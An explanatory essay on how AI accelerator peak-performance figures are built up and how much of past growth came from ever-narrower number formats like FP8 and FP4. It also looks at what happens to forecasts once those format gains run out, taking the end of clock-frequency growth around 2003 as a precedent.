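# Accelerator performance forecasts once number-format gains are exhausted

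## What an accelerator's performance figure measures

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), above all NVIDIA's, or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Makers rate an accelerator by the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and forecasters extend the growth of that figure to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have in later years. The figure has grown partly because accelerators have more and faster circuits, and partly because they calculate with shorter numbers, which have gone from 32 bits each in the early 2010s to 16, then 8, and now 4. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less storage and computation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators. Numbers can only get so short, so a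 forecast has to handle this source of growth separately from the others.

### Operations and matrix units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Current accelerators work at the scale of teraFLOP/s (10¹² per second) and petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ per second).

Nearly all the operations in a modern AI model are part of matrix multiplications. A layer of the model multiplies a grid of learned numbers, its weights, by a grid of numbers that represents the input, its activations. To compute each entry of the result, the accelerator multiplies the numbers in a row of one grid by the corresponding numbers in a column of the other and adds up the products. If the grids measure m × k and k × n, the result has m × n entries, each of which takes k multiplications and about k additions,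 so the full calculation takes about 2mnk FLOP. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 grids takes 137 billion FLOP, or about a seventh of a millisecond at one petaFLOP/s.

A processor could do this one multiplication at a time, but most of its energy would then go into handling instructions. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, says that fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses 30 picojoules, while the single 16-bit multiply-and-add it triggers uses 1.5. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, so the overhead falls from twenty times the energy of the useful work to roughly a quarter of it. Accelerators therefore have matrix units, which are circuits that only multiply matrices. NVIDIA calls its matrix units tensor cores. Google's chips use the same idea, and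 *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory.

### Number formats

A number format is the way a chip stores and multiplies numbers, and its bit width is the number of bits it uses for each value. Floating-point formats divide those bits into three fields, the first of which is a single bit for the sign. The exponent bits hold a power of two and determine the range of sizes the format can cover. The mantissa bits hold the digits after the binary point and determine how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring values. The significand is the mantissa plus an implicit leading 1, which the hardware does not store.

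The table shows the value 2.7 after a chip rounds it to the nearest number in each format. The last column matters later, in the discussion of circuit size.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | 2.7 becomes | Error | Significand width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 2.70000005 | 0.000002% | 24² = 576 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 2.6992 | 0.03% | 11² = 121 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 2.7031 | 0.1% | 8² = 64 |
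| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 2.75 | 1.9% | 4² = 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 3 | 11% | 2² = 4 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and mantissa. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 but has coarser steps than FP16. FP8 also has a second layout, E5M2, with one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit than the first. FP4 has so few bits that it can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

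On its own, such a format would be nearly useless for a model whose weights mostly lie near 0.01, because those weights would all round to zero. The chip therefore divides each small block of values by a shared scale, chosen so that the results fill the range from −6 to 6, and stores the scale once beside the four-bit values. To recover a value, it computes x = x_q × s, where x_q is the four-bit number and s is the scale.

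NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a four-bit format, NVFP4, that gives each block of 16 values an eight-bit scale factor. A block therefore takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. (One further FP32 scale covers the whole matrix and adds almost nothing.) Memory use is lower than with FP8 by a factor of about 1.8. An older format, MXFP4, shares each scale among 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.94. With NVFP4, the scale can be 0.15625, and 0.94 rounds to 0.9375. With MXFP4, the scale must be either 0.125, which can't represent anything above 0.75, or 0.25, with which 0.94 rounds to 1. NVFP4 usually has a smaller error over the whole block, although some individual values can be slightly less accurate than with MXFP4.

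### The peak rate as a product

The peak rate of a chip is the most operations per second it can do in a given format, as the maker states it. It is a product of three terms:

peak rate = matrix units × FLOP per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency

If the maker counts sparsity, the skipping of values treated as zero, it multiplies the figure by another factor, usually 2. *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a worked answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the factors for three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, all in FP16 and without sparsity.

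| Chip | Tensor cores | FLOP per core per cycle | Clock (GHz) | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (PCIe card) | 640 | 128 | 1.37 | 112 |
| A100 | 432 | 512 | 1.41 | 312 |
| H100 (PCIe card) | 456 | 1,024 | 1.62 | 756 |

The peak rate rises almost sevenfold even though every row uses the same format. Nearly all of the increase comes from the middle term, because NVIDIA made each tensor core bigger. A narrower format also raises this term, since the same wires and registers can deliver twice as many values per cycle when each value is half as long. It doesn't directly change the number of units or the clock frequency, but a designer can use the area it frees for more units or the energy it frees for a faster clock.

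NVIDIA's 2022 whitepaper on the H100 breaks down the gain over the A100 in this way, using preliminary figures for the faster SXM version of the chip. The H100 had 22% more processor blocks, tensor cores that did twice as much per cycle in any given format, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and FP8, which contributed another factor of two. These multiply to a headline gain of about 6, which is the growth in peak rate when each chip is measured in its own narrowest format (counting only floating-point formats here, as the A100 could also multiply eight-bit integers). The same-format gain, with both chips in FP16, was 3.2. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who fits a trend to headline gains assumes, often without saying so, that the number of bits per value will keep halving.

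### Why halving the bits can more than double the rate

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. The addition takes little circuitry. The multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two n-bit significands need about n² one-bit products and the adders to sum them. Google Cloud gave this as a reason for choosing BF16 for its TPUs, saying that a multiplier's physical size scales with the square of the mantissa width and that BF16 multipliers take about half the silicon of FP16 ones. WikiChip makes the same comparison using the squares of the significand widths, which are 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16 and 64 for BF16.

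The areas of synthesised circuits fit the square rule fairly well. Under that rule, an FP32 multiplier should be 4.8 times the size of an FP16 one. Dally listed areas of 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometres for a 45-nanometre process, a ratio of 4.7. The fit is looser for integers. Going from 8 to 32 bits should multiply the area by 16, but in Dally's list the area grows by a factor of 12.

Halving the bit width, as in going from BF16 to FP8 or from FP8 to FP4, cuts its square to a quarter. A designer could then in principle fit four multipliers in the space of one, although the wiring that feeds them would carry only twice as many values. This is why a halving usually doubles the stated rate and sometimes does more. In the specifications that Tom's Hardware published for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, the BF16 rate is 4 petaFLOP/s and the FP8 rate is 17.5, more than four times as high. A chip's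 speed in a format also depends heavily on how much silicon the maker gives that format, so the ratio doesn't reflect circuit physics alone. The same list has eight-bit integers at only 0.25 quadrillion operations per second, a seventieth of the FP8 rate at the same bit width.

The square rule also covers only the multiplier. The products still have to be added to a running total, which needs many more bits than the inputs so that small contributions aren't lost to rounding. The H100's FP8 tensor cores, for example, add up their products in FP16 or FP32.

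### Dense, sparse and achieved rates

NVIDIA's chips since the A100 support 2:4 sparsity. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that two values in every group of four are set to zero, the hardware tracks which two remain, and the matrix unit skips the zeros and runs at twice the rate. A sparse rate counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, while a dense rate excludes them. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists the sparse rates, with a footnote that the figures are half as high without sparsity. By Dally's round numbers, the H100 does 1 petaFLOP/s in BF16 dense, 2 in BF16 sparse, 2 in FP8 dense and 4 in FP8 sparse. Comparing one chip's dense BF16 rate with another's sparse FP8 rate would therefore show a fourfold difference even if both chips were H100s.

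Even the dense rate is a ceiling, and the achieved rate, meaning the useful operations per second on a real task, is lower for several reasons. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that the H100 reaches its power limit before it reaches its theoretical 2,000 teraFLOP/s. Memory also limits the achieved rate. When a language model writes an answer token by token, the chip has to read weights from memory for each step, and NVIDIA, in its July 2026 description of Rubin, calls this phase fundamentally bound by the memory system. Chips also wait for data from other chips, and small or awkwardly shaped matrices leave parts of a matrix unit idle.

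Software can close some of the gap between an accelerator's peak rate and the rate it achieves. Dally showed training benchmarks in which software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster over two and a half years, with no change to its peak rate. So a trend in peak rates shows how the hardware's limit changes, and useful work can grow faster or slower than that limit.

### The assumption that halving stops at FP4

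The assumption under study is that accelerators will keep multiplying four-bit numbers (FP4) and never gain another general doubling in performance by moving to two-bit ones. This applies only to arithmetic, since numbers can be stored in fewer bits. Rubin has a mode that stores each weight as a three-bit index into a small table, but according to Ibarra and colleagues, it looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8. Whether chipmakers plan narrower arithmetic is a separate question. Two arguments support the assumption.

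The first is accuracy, because below four bits a model loses more from rounding than it gains from the extra parameters or speed that the saved bits allow. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at equal total size in bits, so that a four-bit model could have four times the parameters of a 16-bit one. Going from 16 bits to 4 improved accuracy throughout, but going on to 3 and 2 reduced it. This result is limited evidence on its own, because the study narrowed only the weights, and only after training, and its larger three-bit models came close to the four-bit ones. *QuEST* (2025) is more relevant to a chip's arithmetic, because it trained models with both weights and activations in narrow formats. It also found an apparent optimum at four bits for a fixed amount of computation at run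 time, even though its method could train stably at one bit.

The second ground is that the adders, accumulators and scaling logic around a multiplier do not shrink in step with the format. Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, generated circuits for many formats and found that the accumulator took 39–66% of the arithmetic area. Their complete FP4 system occupied 0.606 square millimetres, 14% less than the 0.708 of their FP8 system at equal throughput. These were small designs for edge devices in an old 28-nanometre process, and the areas include memory and control logic, so the saving will differ in a data-centre chip. Power fell by about 41%, which matters for accelerators that reach their power limit first. Finer scales increase area. In the area model from *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), a tensor core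 with eight-bit fractional scales like NVFP4's is 12.6% larger than one with power-of-two scales.

Even if both grounds turned out to be weak, only two halvings would remain, from four bits to two and from two to one. The number format is therefore a one-time lever, meaning a source of growth that stops once chips reach a limit. Smaller transistors are a recurring lever, which designers can use again in each generation, even if they get less from it each time. The distinction matters because growth compounds. In an invented chip line, the peak rate rises fourfold per generation, with a factor of two from halving the bits and a factor of two from everything else. Three generations after the halving stops, extrapolating the old trend gives 64 times the peak rate at the time it stopped, but the chips reach only 8 times that rate.

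## How much of past growth came from narrower number formats

The most detailed estimate comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, who breaks the performance growth of NVIDIA's GPUs into factors that multiply to the total. His 2023 version runs from the K20X, a 2012 GPU that did 3.94 teraFLOP/s in FP32, to the H100, which does about 4,000 trillion operations per second in eight-bit formats with sparsity. That is a gain of 1,000 times in ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the series to the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU. Its sparse FP4 rate of 20,000 teraFLOP/s brings the gain to about 5,000 times in twelve years.

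The factors multiply, so comparing their sizes fairly requires logarithms. A factor f in a total gain G accounts for ln f / ln G of the growth, so two doublings together count as much as one quadrupling.

| Source of the gain | 2023 version (to H100) | Share | 2024 version (to B200) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
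| Process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

Complex instructions are mainly those that multiply whole matrices, process means the move to smaller transistors, and die size refers to the B200's second die. Number formats are the largest factor in both versions. Without their 32-fold contribution, the total gain over twelve years falls from 4,800-fold to 150-fold, and annual growth falls from a factor of 2.0 to a factor of 1.5.

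The two versions differ by the step from the H100 to the B200. In that step, number formats and die size each contributed a factor of 2 and process technology a factor of 1.2, while complex instructions and sparsity contributed nothing.

The 1.5 times a year describes past growth and would make a poor forecast, because most of the remaining 150-fold gain came from sources that are also diminishing. In the National University of Singapore lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put the instruction overhead of current GPUs at about 11% of the energy that goes into arithmetic. Removing all of it would save about a tenth of the combined energy, so cutting overhead can't provide a second factor of 12.5. Process and die size alone gave a factor of 6, or 1.16 times a year.

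Dally told the audience that chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that he couldn't discuss some of the methods because upcoming GPUs will use them. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) also reports that he expects further gains below FP4. This counts against the assumption that halving stops at four bits, although Dally works for the company that sells the chips and gave no rates. His one concrete example, codes that use less than one bit per symbol, concerns how a chip stores numbers and wouldn't necessarily make its multipliers faster. He also said that the step after FP4 will be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16.

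### Why the split depends on the accounting

Narrow formats and matrix instructions arrived at nearly the same time. NVIDIA's P100 added fast FP16 arithmetic in 2016, the V100 added matrix instructions for FP16 in 2017, and the next generation added them for eight-bit integers. Each change made the other more valuable, so there is no single correct way to divide the performance growth between them.

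Dally's energy figures from earlier, together with his 4.6 picojoules for an FP32 multiply-and-add, make it possible to work an example. A single FP16 multiply-and-add costs 31.5 picojoules including the 30 of overhead, while a matrix instruction does 64 of them for 140, or 2.2 each. Suppose a designer moves from single FP32 operations to FP16 matrix instructions in two steps:

- If the format changes first, the energy per multiply-and-add falls from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules, a factor of only 1.1, because the instruction overhead swamps the saving. The matrix instruction then gives a factor of 14.
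- If the matrix instruction comes first, still in FP32, the energy falls to about 5.1 picojoules, a factor of 6.8. The narrower format then gives a factor of 2.3.

The total gain is about 16 either way. In logarithms, however, the format supplies 3% of it in one order and 30% in the other. (The example assumes that a 32-bit matrix instruction would have the same overhead as a 16-bit one, which is somewhat generous to it.)

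The size of the format factor is also open to question. In the Singapore lecture, Dally derived it from the square rule for multipliers: four times less energy from FP32 to FP16, four times less again at eight bits, and "almost" another four at four bits. Those numbers multiply to nearly 64, and reaching 32 requires counting the last halving as a factor of 2. NVIDIA's stated rates usually just double with each halving, which would make the factor 8. These choices change the result a good deal:

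| Gain credited to each halving | Format factor | Share of the 4,800 | Growth a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 8 | 25% | 1.7 times |
| Dally's list | 32 | 41% | 1.5 times |
| Quadruple | 64 | 49% | 1.4 times |

The factor of 32 may be too high for another reason. Dally justifies the factors for formats, instructions and sparsity by the energy they save, and he measured the process factor by performance per watt. These four factors multiply to 2,400, but the 2024 slides put the efficiency improvement over the same twelve years at 1,250 times. The list therefore seems to overcount energy savings by about a factor of two, though the slides don't make clear where.

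Published rates give a different breakdown of the 1,000-fold gain between the K20X and the H100. In Epoch AI's collected specifications, the H100's ordinary FP32 rate, without matrix units, is about 17 times the K20X's. Going from FP32 to FP16 on the H100's ordinary cores doubles the rate. Moving the FP16 work to the tensor cores multiplies it by about 7.5, going to eight bits doubles it, and sparsity doubles it again. The product is still about 1,000, but number formats contribute a factor of 4 and a share of 20%, which is half their share in Dally's 2023 list.

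Most of the disagreement is about the factor of 17, which covers everything that made the H100 faster at plain FP32, including more transistors, a faster clock and a much higher power limit. Dally's list has only a process factor of 2.5 for all of this, and because that factor is per watt, it leaves out whatever NVIDIA gained by letting the chip draw more power. The breakdown by published rates, however, probably understates the gain from formats, because the small size of 16-bit multipliers is part of the reason NVIDIA could fit so many into each tensor core.

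For a forecast, the share of past growth that came from narrower formats matters less than how much growth is lost each time number width isn't halved again. By these two ways of counting, each missing halving removes a factor of at least 2, the usual change in the stated rate, and at most about 4, the saving in the multiplier itself.

### Growth measured in one format

Another approach is to measure how fast the peak rate grows within one format. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, but gives no interval for this estimate. The chips and their datasheet rates come from the database behind Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, which covers processors from many makers that developers used to train a notable model or that were clearly built for machine learning. Tensor cores have a separate series, so the 36% is meant to show growth without them.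 The separation is imperfect, because the ordinary FP16 series lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOP/s but the B200 at 2,200, which is its tensor-core rate. If anything, entries like this make the trend steeper.

An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), does give an interval. It used 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, with 1,948 other GPUs for comparison. The accelerators' FP32 rate doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6 years, which Epoch calculated by repeating the fit on 1,000 random redraws of the data (bootstrap samples). This is growth of 35% a year, with a range of 31% to 39%. The other GPUs had almost the same trend.

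Tensor cores and narrower formats came on top of that trend. Comparing each chip with its own FP32 rate, the 2023 study found average speedups of about 5 times for TF32 (a 19-bit NVIDIA format that runs on tensor cores), 8 times for FP16 on tensor cores, 13 times for eight-bit integers and 18 times for four-bit integers. Epoch equated such speedups with three to nine years of ordinary progress. A later comparison by Epoch AI, which uses the aggregate trends, has 6, 11 and 13 times for the first three and attributes about half of the overall improvement since their introduction to these features together. (It also says that the H100 is 59 times faster in eight-bit integers than in FP32. The dense rates in its own table give 30, and 59 fits the sparse rate.)

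The half covers number formats and matrix units together. Their contributions are hard to separate because, according to the 2023 study, chips with narrow formats also gained matrix-multiplication instructions and hardware data compression, and they needed fewer buffers. All of these changes raised operations per unit of chip area.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (January 2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT report a much higher growth rate for a single format. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each specification against time. A slope of β corresponds to annual growth of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / β. They also charted 90% confidence intervals around the growth rates.

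| Dense peak rate | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, all 102 GPUs | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32, all 102 GPUs | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP16, best GPU of each year | 69% | 1.32 years |

Counting sparsity adds roughly ten percentage points to the first two rates, while growth per dollar is slower.

The gap between 62% and Epoch's 36% has two causes, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch gives weight to many chips that few developers use, and it treats tensor cores separately, whereas the MIT group switches to the tensor-core rate as soon as a GPU has one. They justify the switch by arguing that tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same space on the chip. This is reasonable for measuring what a buyer got, but it is a drawback for forecasting because it includes a jump in the trend that can't recur in the same form. By Dally's figures, the V100, which came a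 year after the P100 and used the same 16-nanometre process, was 5.9 times as fast in FP16, mostly because it had matrix instructions.

The two series also include some narrowing. NVIDIA's GPUs had no fast FP16 arithmetic before 2016, so the FP16 series uses FP32 rates for the earlier years and includes one halving of number length. A factor of two over eighteen years adds about 4% a year, and removing it would lower the series' annual growth from 62% to roughly 56%. The FP32 series has a similar problem from 2020, when it switches to TF32. On the H100, the TF32 rate is about seven times the ordinary FP32 rate, so the series' 51% annual growth includes gains from both a new kind of circuit and a shorter number format.

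Starting from the V100 avoids both jumps because it already had tensor cores for FP16. Between June 2017 and August 2025, the dense 16-bit rate of NVIDIA's top GPU grew 44% a year, from 125 teraFLOP/s to the 2,500 that Epoch lists for the B300. Per die, it grew 33% a year, close to Epoch's long-run trend. Headline performance grew 78% a year over the same period, ending with the B300's 14,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4. These growth rates are calculated from two chips and are not fitted trends.

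Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", the claim named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI performance per GPU grows far faster than Moore's law would suggest. Huang's 2024 version compares the P100 in 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200 in 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in sparse FP4. That is growth of 138% a year, nearly double the 73% that the MIT group finds for FP16 with sparsity. They call the higher figure an overestimate and consider it implausible that bit widths can keep falling.

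The criticism of the method is right, but comparing 138% with 73% overstates the effect of mixing formats. The 138% figure covers eight years that include the arrival of tensor cores, while the 73% figure covers eighteen years. Between the two GPUs used for the 138% figure, the dense 16-bit rate grew about 116-fold, or 81% a year. Mixing formats and counting sparsity therefore raised the apparent annual growth from 81% to 138%. The rest of the gap, from 73% to 81%, comes from the choice of period and chips.

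Google's TPUs are a useful check because the first one, in 2015, already used eight-bit integers. It performed 92 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's table. The TPU v6e of 2024 performs about 1,800 trillion in the same format, which is growth of 39% a year over nine years with no change in bit width. This again compares only two chips, and they had different purposes, but it suggests that growth of 35% to 45% a year isn't specific to NVIDIA.

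### Recent generations, format by format

The table gives dense rates in petaFLOP/s for one GPU. The GB200 and GB300 rows cover the versions of the Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs that NVIDIA pairs with its own CPUs. The B200 and B300, which go into ordinary eight-GPU servers, are usually rated about 10% lower.

| GPU | Dies | Transistors (billions) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
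| H100 | 1 | 80 | 0.99 | 2 | – |
| GB200 | 2 | 208 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 | 2 | 208 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 2 | 336 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

The Rubin rates are from NVIDIA, whose better-known figure of 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 assumes sparsity. Rubin's transistor count is from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The GB200's FP4 rate is half of Dally's sparse figure, and it agrees with Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, which says Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s is 3.5 times Blackwell's rate. The GB300's FP4 rate is the least certain entry. It comes from Sun's notes from a 2026 trade show, which put a rack of 72 GPUs at 1.1 exaFLOP/s, or about 15 petaFLOP/s each. Del Sozzo and colleagues give 14 petaFLOP/s for the B300.

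Headline performance rose by a factor of 5 from the H100 to the GB200, from 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8 to 10 in FP4. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of 2, which leaves a same-format gain of 2.5. The GB200 also has two dies where the H100 has one, so the same-format gain per die is only 1.25. With the B200's slightly lower rates, the three figures are 4.5, 2.25 and about 1.1. A forecaster who expected another factor of 5 from the next generation would be assuming that the number of bits would halve again and the number of dies would double again.

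The step from the GB200 to Rubin is different because both have FP4 and two dies. The transistor count and the BF16 rate each increased by a factor of 1.6, while the FP8 and FP4 rates each increased by a factor of 3.5. The extra transistors can explain a factor of 1.6 of that headline gain. The remaining factor of 2.2 exists only in the narrow formats, because NVIDIA gave them more of the chip's arithmetic circuitry than it gave BF16.

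BF16 throughput per transistor has barely changed. The H100 does 12.4 teraFLOP/s per billion transistors, the GB200 12.0 and Rubin 11.9. Nearly all of the growth in BF16 throughput over these generations came from adding transistors. In FP4, the same ratio rose from 48 on the GB200 to 72 on the GB300 and 104 on Rubin.

The same-format gain depends on which format a forecaster holds fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their study because the rate usually doubles when the bit width halves, so the 16-bit trend would also approximate the trends in those formats. They noted that the B300 is an exception, with an FP4 rate 3.1 times its FP8 rate. Rubin's FP8 rate is another exception.

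A trend fitted to BF16 performance would have missed more than half of Rubin's improvement in the formats NVIDIA now designs for. A trend fitted to FP4 performance captures that improvement, but it has only three data points so far, all from a period when NVIDIA was still shifting circuitry towards FP4.

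## The end of clock-frequency growth as a precedent

Until about 2003, processors got faster mainly because their clock frequencies rose, and the semiconductor industry's roadmaps projected that this rise would continue for another fifteen years. Instead, clock frequencies levelled off almost at once. We can therefore check how far the forecasts missed and how much of the lost growth other improvements replaced.

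### Why smaller transistors allowed faster clocks

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when designers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor. That factor has typically been 1.4 per generation, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). Each logic gate, a circuit of a few transistors, then takes half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. The wires between gates get shorter, which reduces their capacitance (the charge they need per volt) by a factor of 1.4. The gates also switch 1.4 times as fast, so the clock frequency can rise by the same factor.

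All of this affects the power that a chip uses for switching:

power per area = gates per area × capacitance per gate × clock frequency × voltage²

The table applies the formula to one generation. The voltage falls with the dimensions in the first column, as Dennard proposed, and stays fixed in the other two.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock cut to hold power |
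|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Gates × clock frequency | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |

The last row is a rough measure of how much computation a given area can do per second. When voltage falls with each generation, it grows 2.8-fold per generation with no increase in power. When voltage and the power budget are fixed, it grows only 1.4-fold, and the clock has to slow down unless designers leave some gates idle.

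### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. When designers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower this threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it rises depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change any of these.

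In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005) give an example in which leakage rises about tenfold for every 80 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage. Their best threshold for a 90-nanometre circuit running at 1 volt is 182 millivolts. One more Dennard step would lower it to 130 millivolts and raise each transistor's leakage more than fourfold. Leakage in a well-optimised design was already about 30% of the switching power, so the threshold could not be lowered by several such steps.

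From the mid-1990s, supply voltage followed a rule of about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size. The rule stopped holding at 130 nanometres, and earlier in the fastest processors. At 65 nanometres it would have given 0.65 volts, but the industry's 2007 roadmap listed 1.1 volts for high-performance chips. Since switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, each switch used almost three times as much energy as it would have at 0.65 volts.

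Designers had also used up their thermal margin by the time the voltage stopped falling. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock frequency had doubled with each generation, faster than transistors improved, and that power density had risen 30-fold since the 1980s.

### Clock speeds before and after

Intel had planned to release Tejas, its next Pentium 4, in 2005, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk. In May 2004 it cancelled both and brought forward its dual-core chips, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the power consumption of high-frequency chips and Intel's trouble making them in its 90-nanometre process. The Register (2004) also cited the heat of Prescott, the first 90-nanometre Pentium 4 for desktops.

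*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the first chapter of the textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), gives the long-run record of how each year's best processors performed on SPEC's integer benchmarks, a standard set of ordinary programs.

| Period | Performance growth a year | Clock growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% |
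| 2003–2011 | 23% | about 0% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | about 0% |
| Since 2015 | 9% | about 0% |

Since 2007 the best performance scores have come from compilers that automatically spread a program over several processor cores, so a single core has probably improved more slowly than the table suggests. The clock figures leave out turbo mode, in which a chip briefly runs faster until it gets too warm. Turbo frequencies rose about 2% a year from 2011 to 2022.

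### What the roadmaps projected

The clock-frequency forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared plan, became more optimistic as the limit came closer. A new edition appeared every two years. The 1999 edition forecast clocks of 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The 2001 edition, whose frequency table Kahng (2002) reproduced, raised the 2005 forecast to 5.2 GHz and predicted 6.7 GHz for 2007. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised the 2007 forecast to 9.3 GHz and predicted 53 GHz for 2018.

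The table compares the 2003 and 2007 editions with the clock frequencies of the best-performing processors in Hennessy and colleagues' record. Turbo frequencies are in brackets.

| Year | Projected in 2003 (GHz) | Projected in 2007 (GHz) | Reached (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.0 | – | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 (3.6) |
| 2015 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 (4.2) |
| 2022 | – | 14.3 | 3.2 (5.1) |

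The 2003 projection was too high by a factor of more than four after seven years and more than eight after twelve. Some processors ran faster than the ones in the table, but still far below the projection. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) mentions IBM's POWER6 at 4.7 GHz as a possible exception to the stall. The roadmap's numbers were also partly targets for suppliers, so the miss was only partly a forecasting error.

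Even so, the 2003 figures are inconsistent. Between 2003 and 2018, the number of transistors on a high-performance chip was forecast to grow 32-fold and the clock frequency 18-fold, while the voltage fell from 1.2 to 0.7 volts and feature sizes shrank to about 18% of their starting value. If the same share of transistors switches in each cycle, the switching-power formula gives about 35 times the power, but the same edition's power limit only doubled, from 149 to 300 watts.

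ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) warned that chips built with existing circuit and architecture techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap. Yet the roadmap's 2005 edition still projected that clock frequency would grow as fast as transistor speed, about 17% a year, through 2022. The working groups didn't lower that rate until ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), three years after Intel cancelled Tejas. They cited a limit of about 200 watts per chip, but their new forecast of 8% a year was still too high.

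### What replaced frequency

When clock frequencies stopped rising, chipmakers immediately turned to adding cores. Slowing a core reduces its power by a larger percentage than its speed, because the voltage can fall too. In Hennessy and colleagues' example, reducing voltage and frequency by 15% each cuts power to 61% of its original level. Two such cores do up to 1.7 times the work of one full-speed core while using about 1.2 times the power.

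The gain from adding cores depends on the program. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n), a relation known as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, eight cores give a speedup of 4.7, and the speedup can't exceed 10 however many cores are added. A web server that handles thousands of independent requests can keep many cores busy, but an ordinary desktop program often can't.

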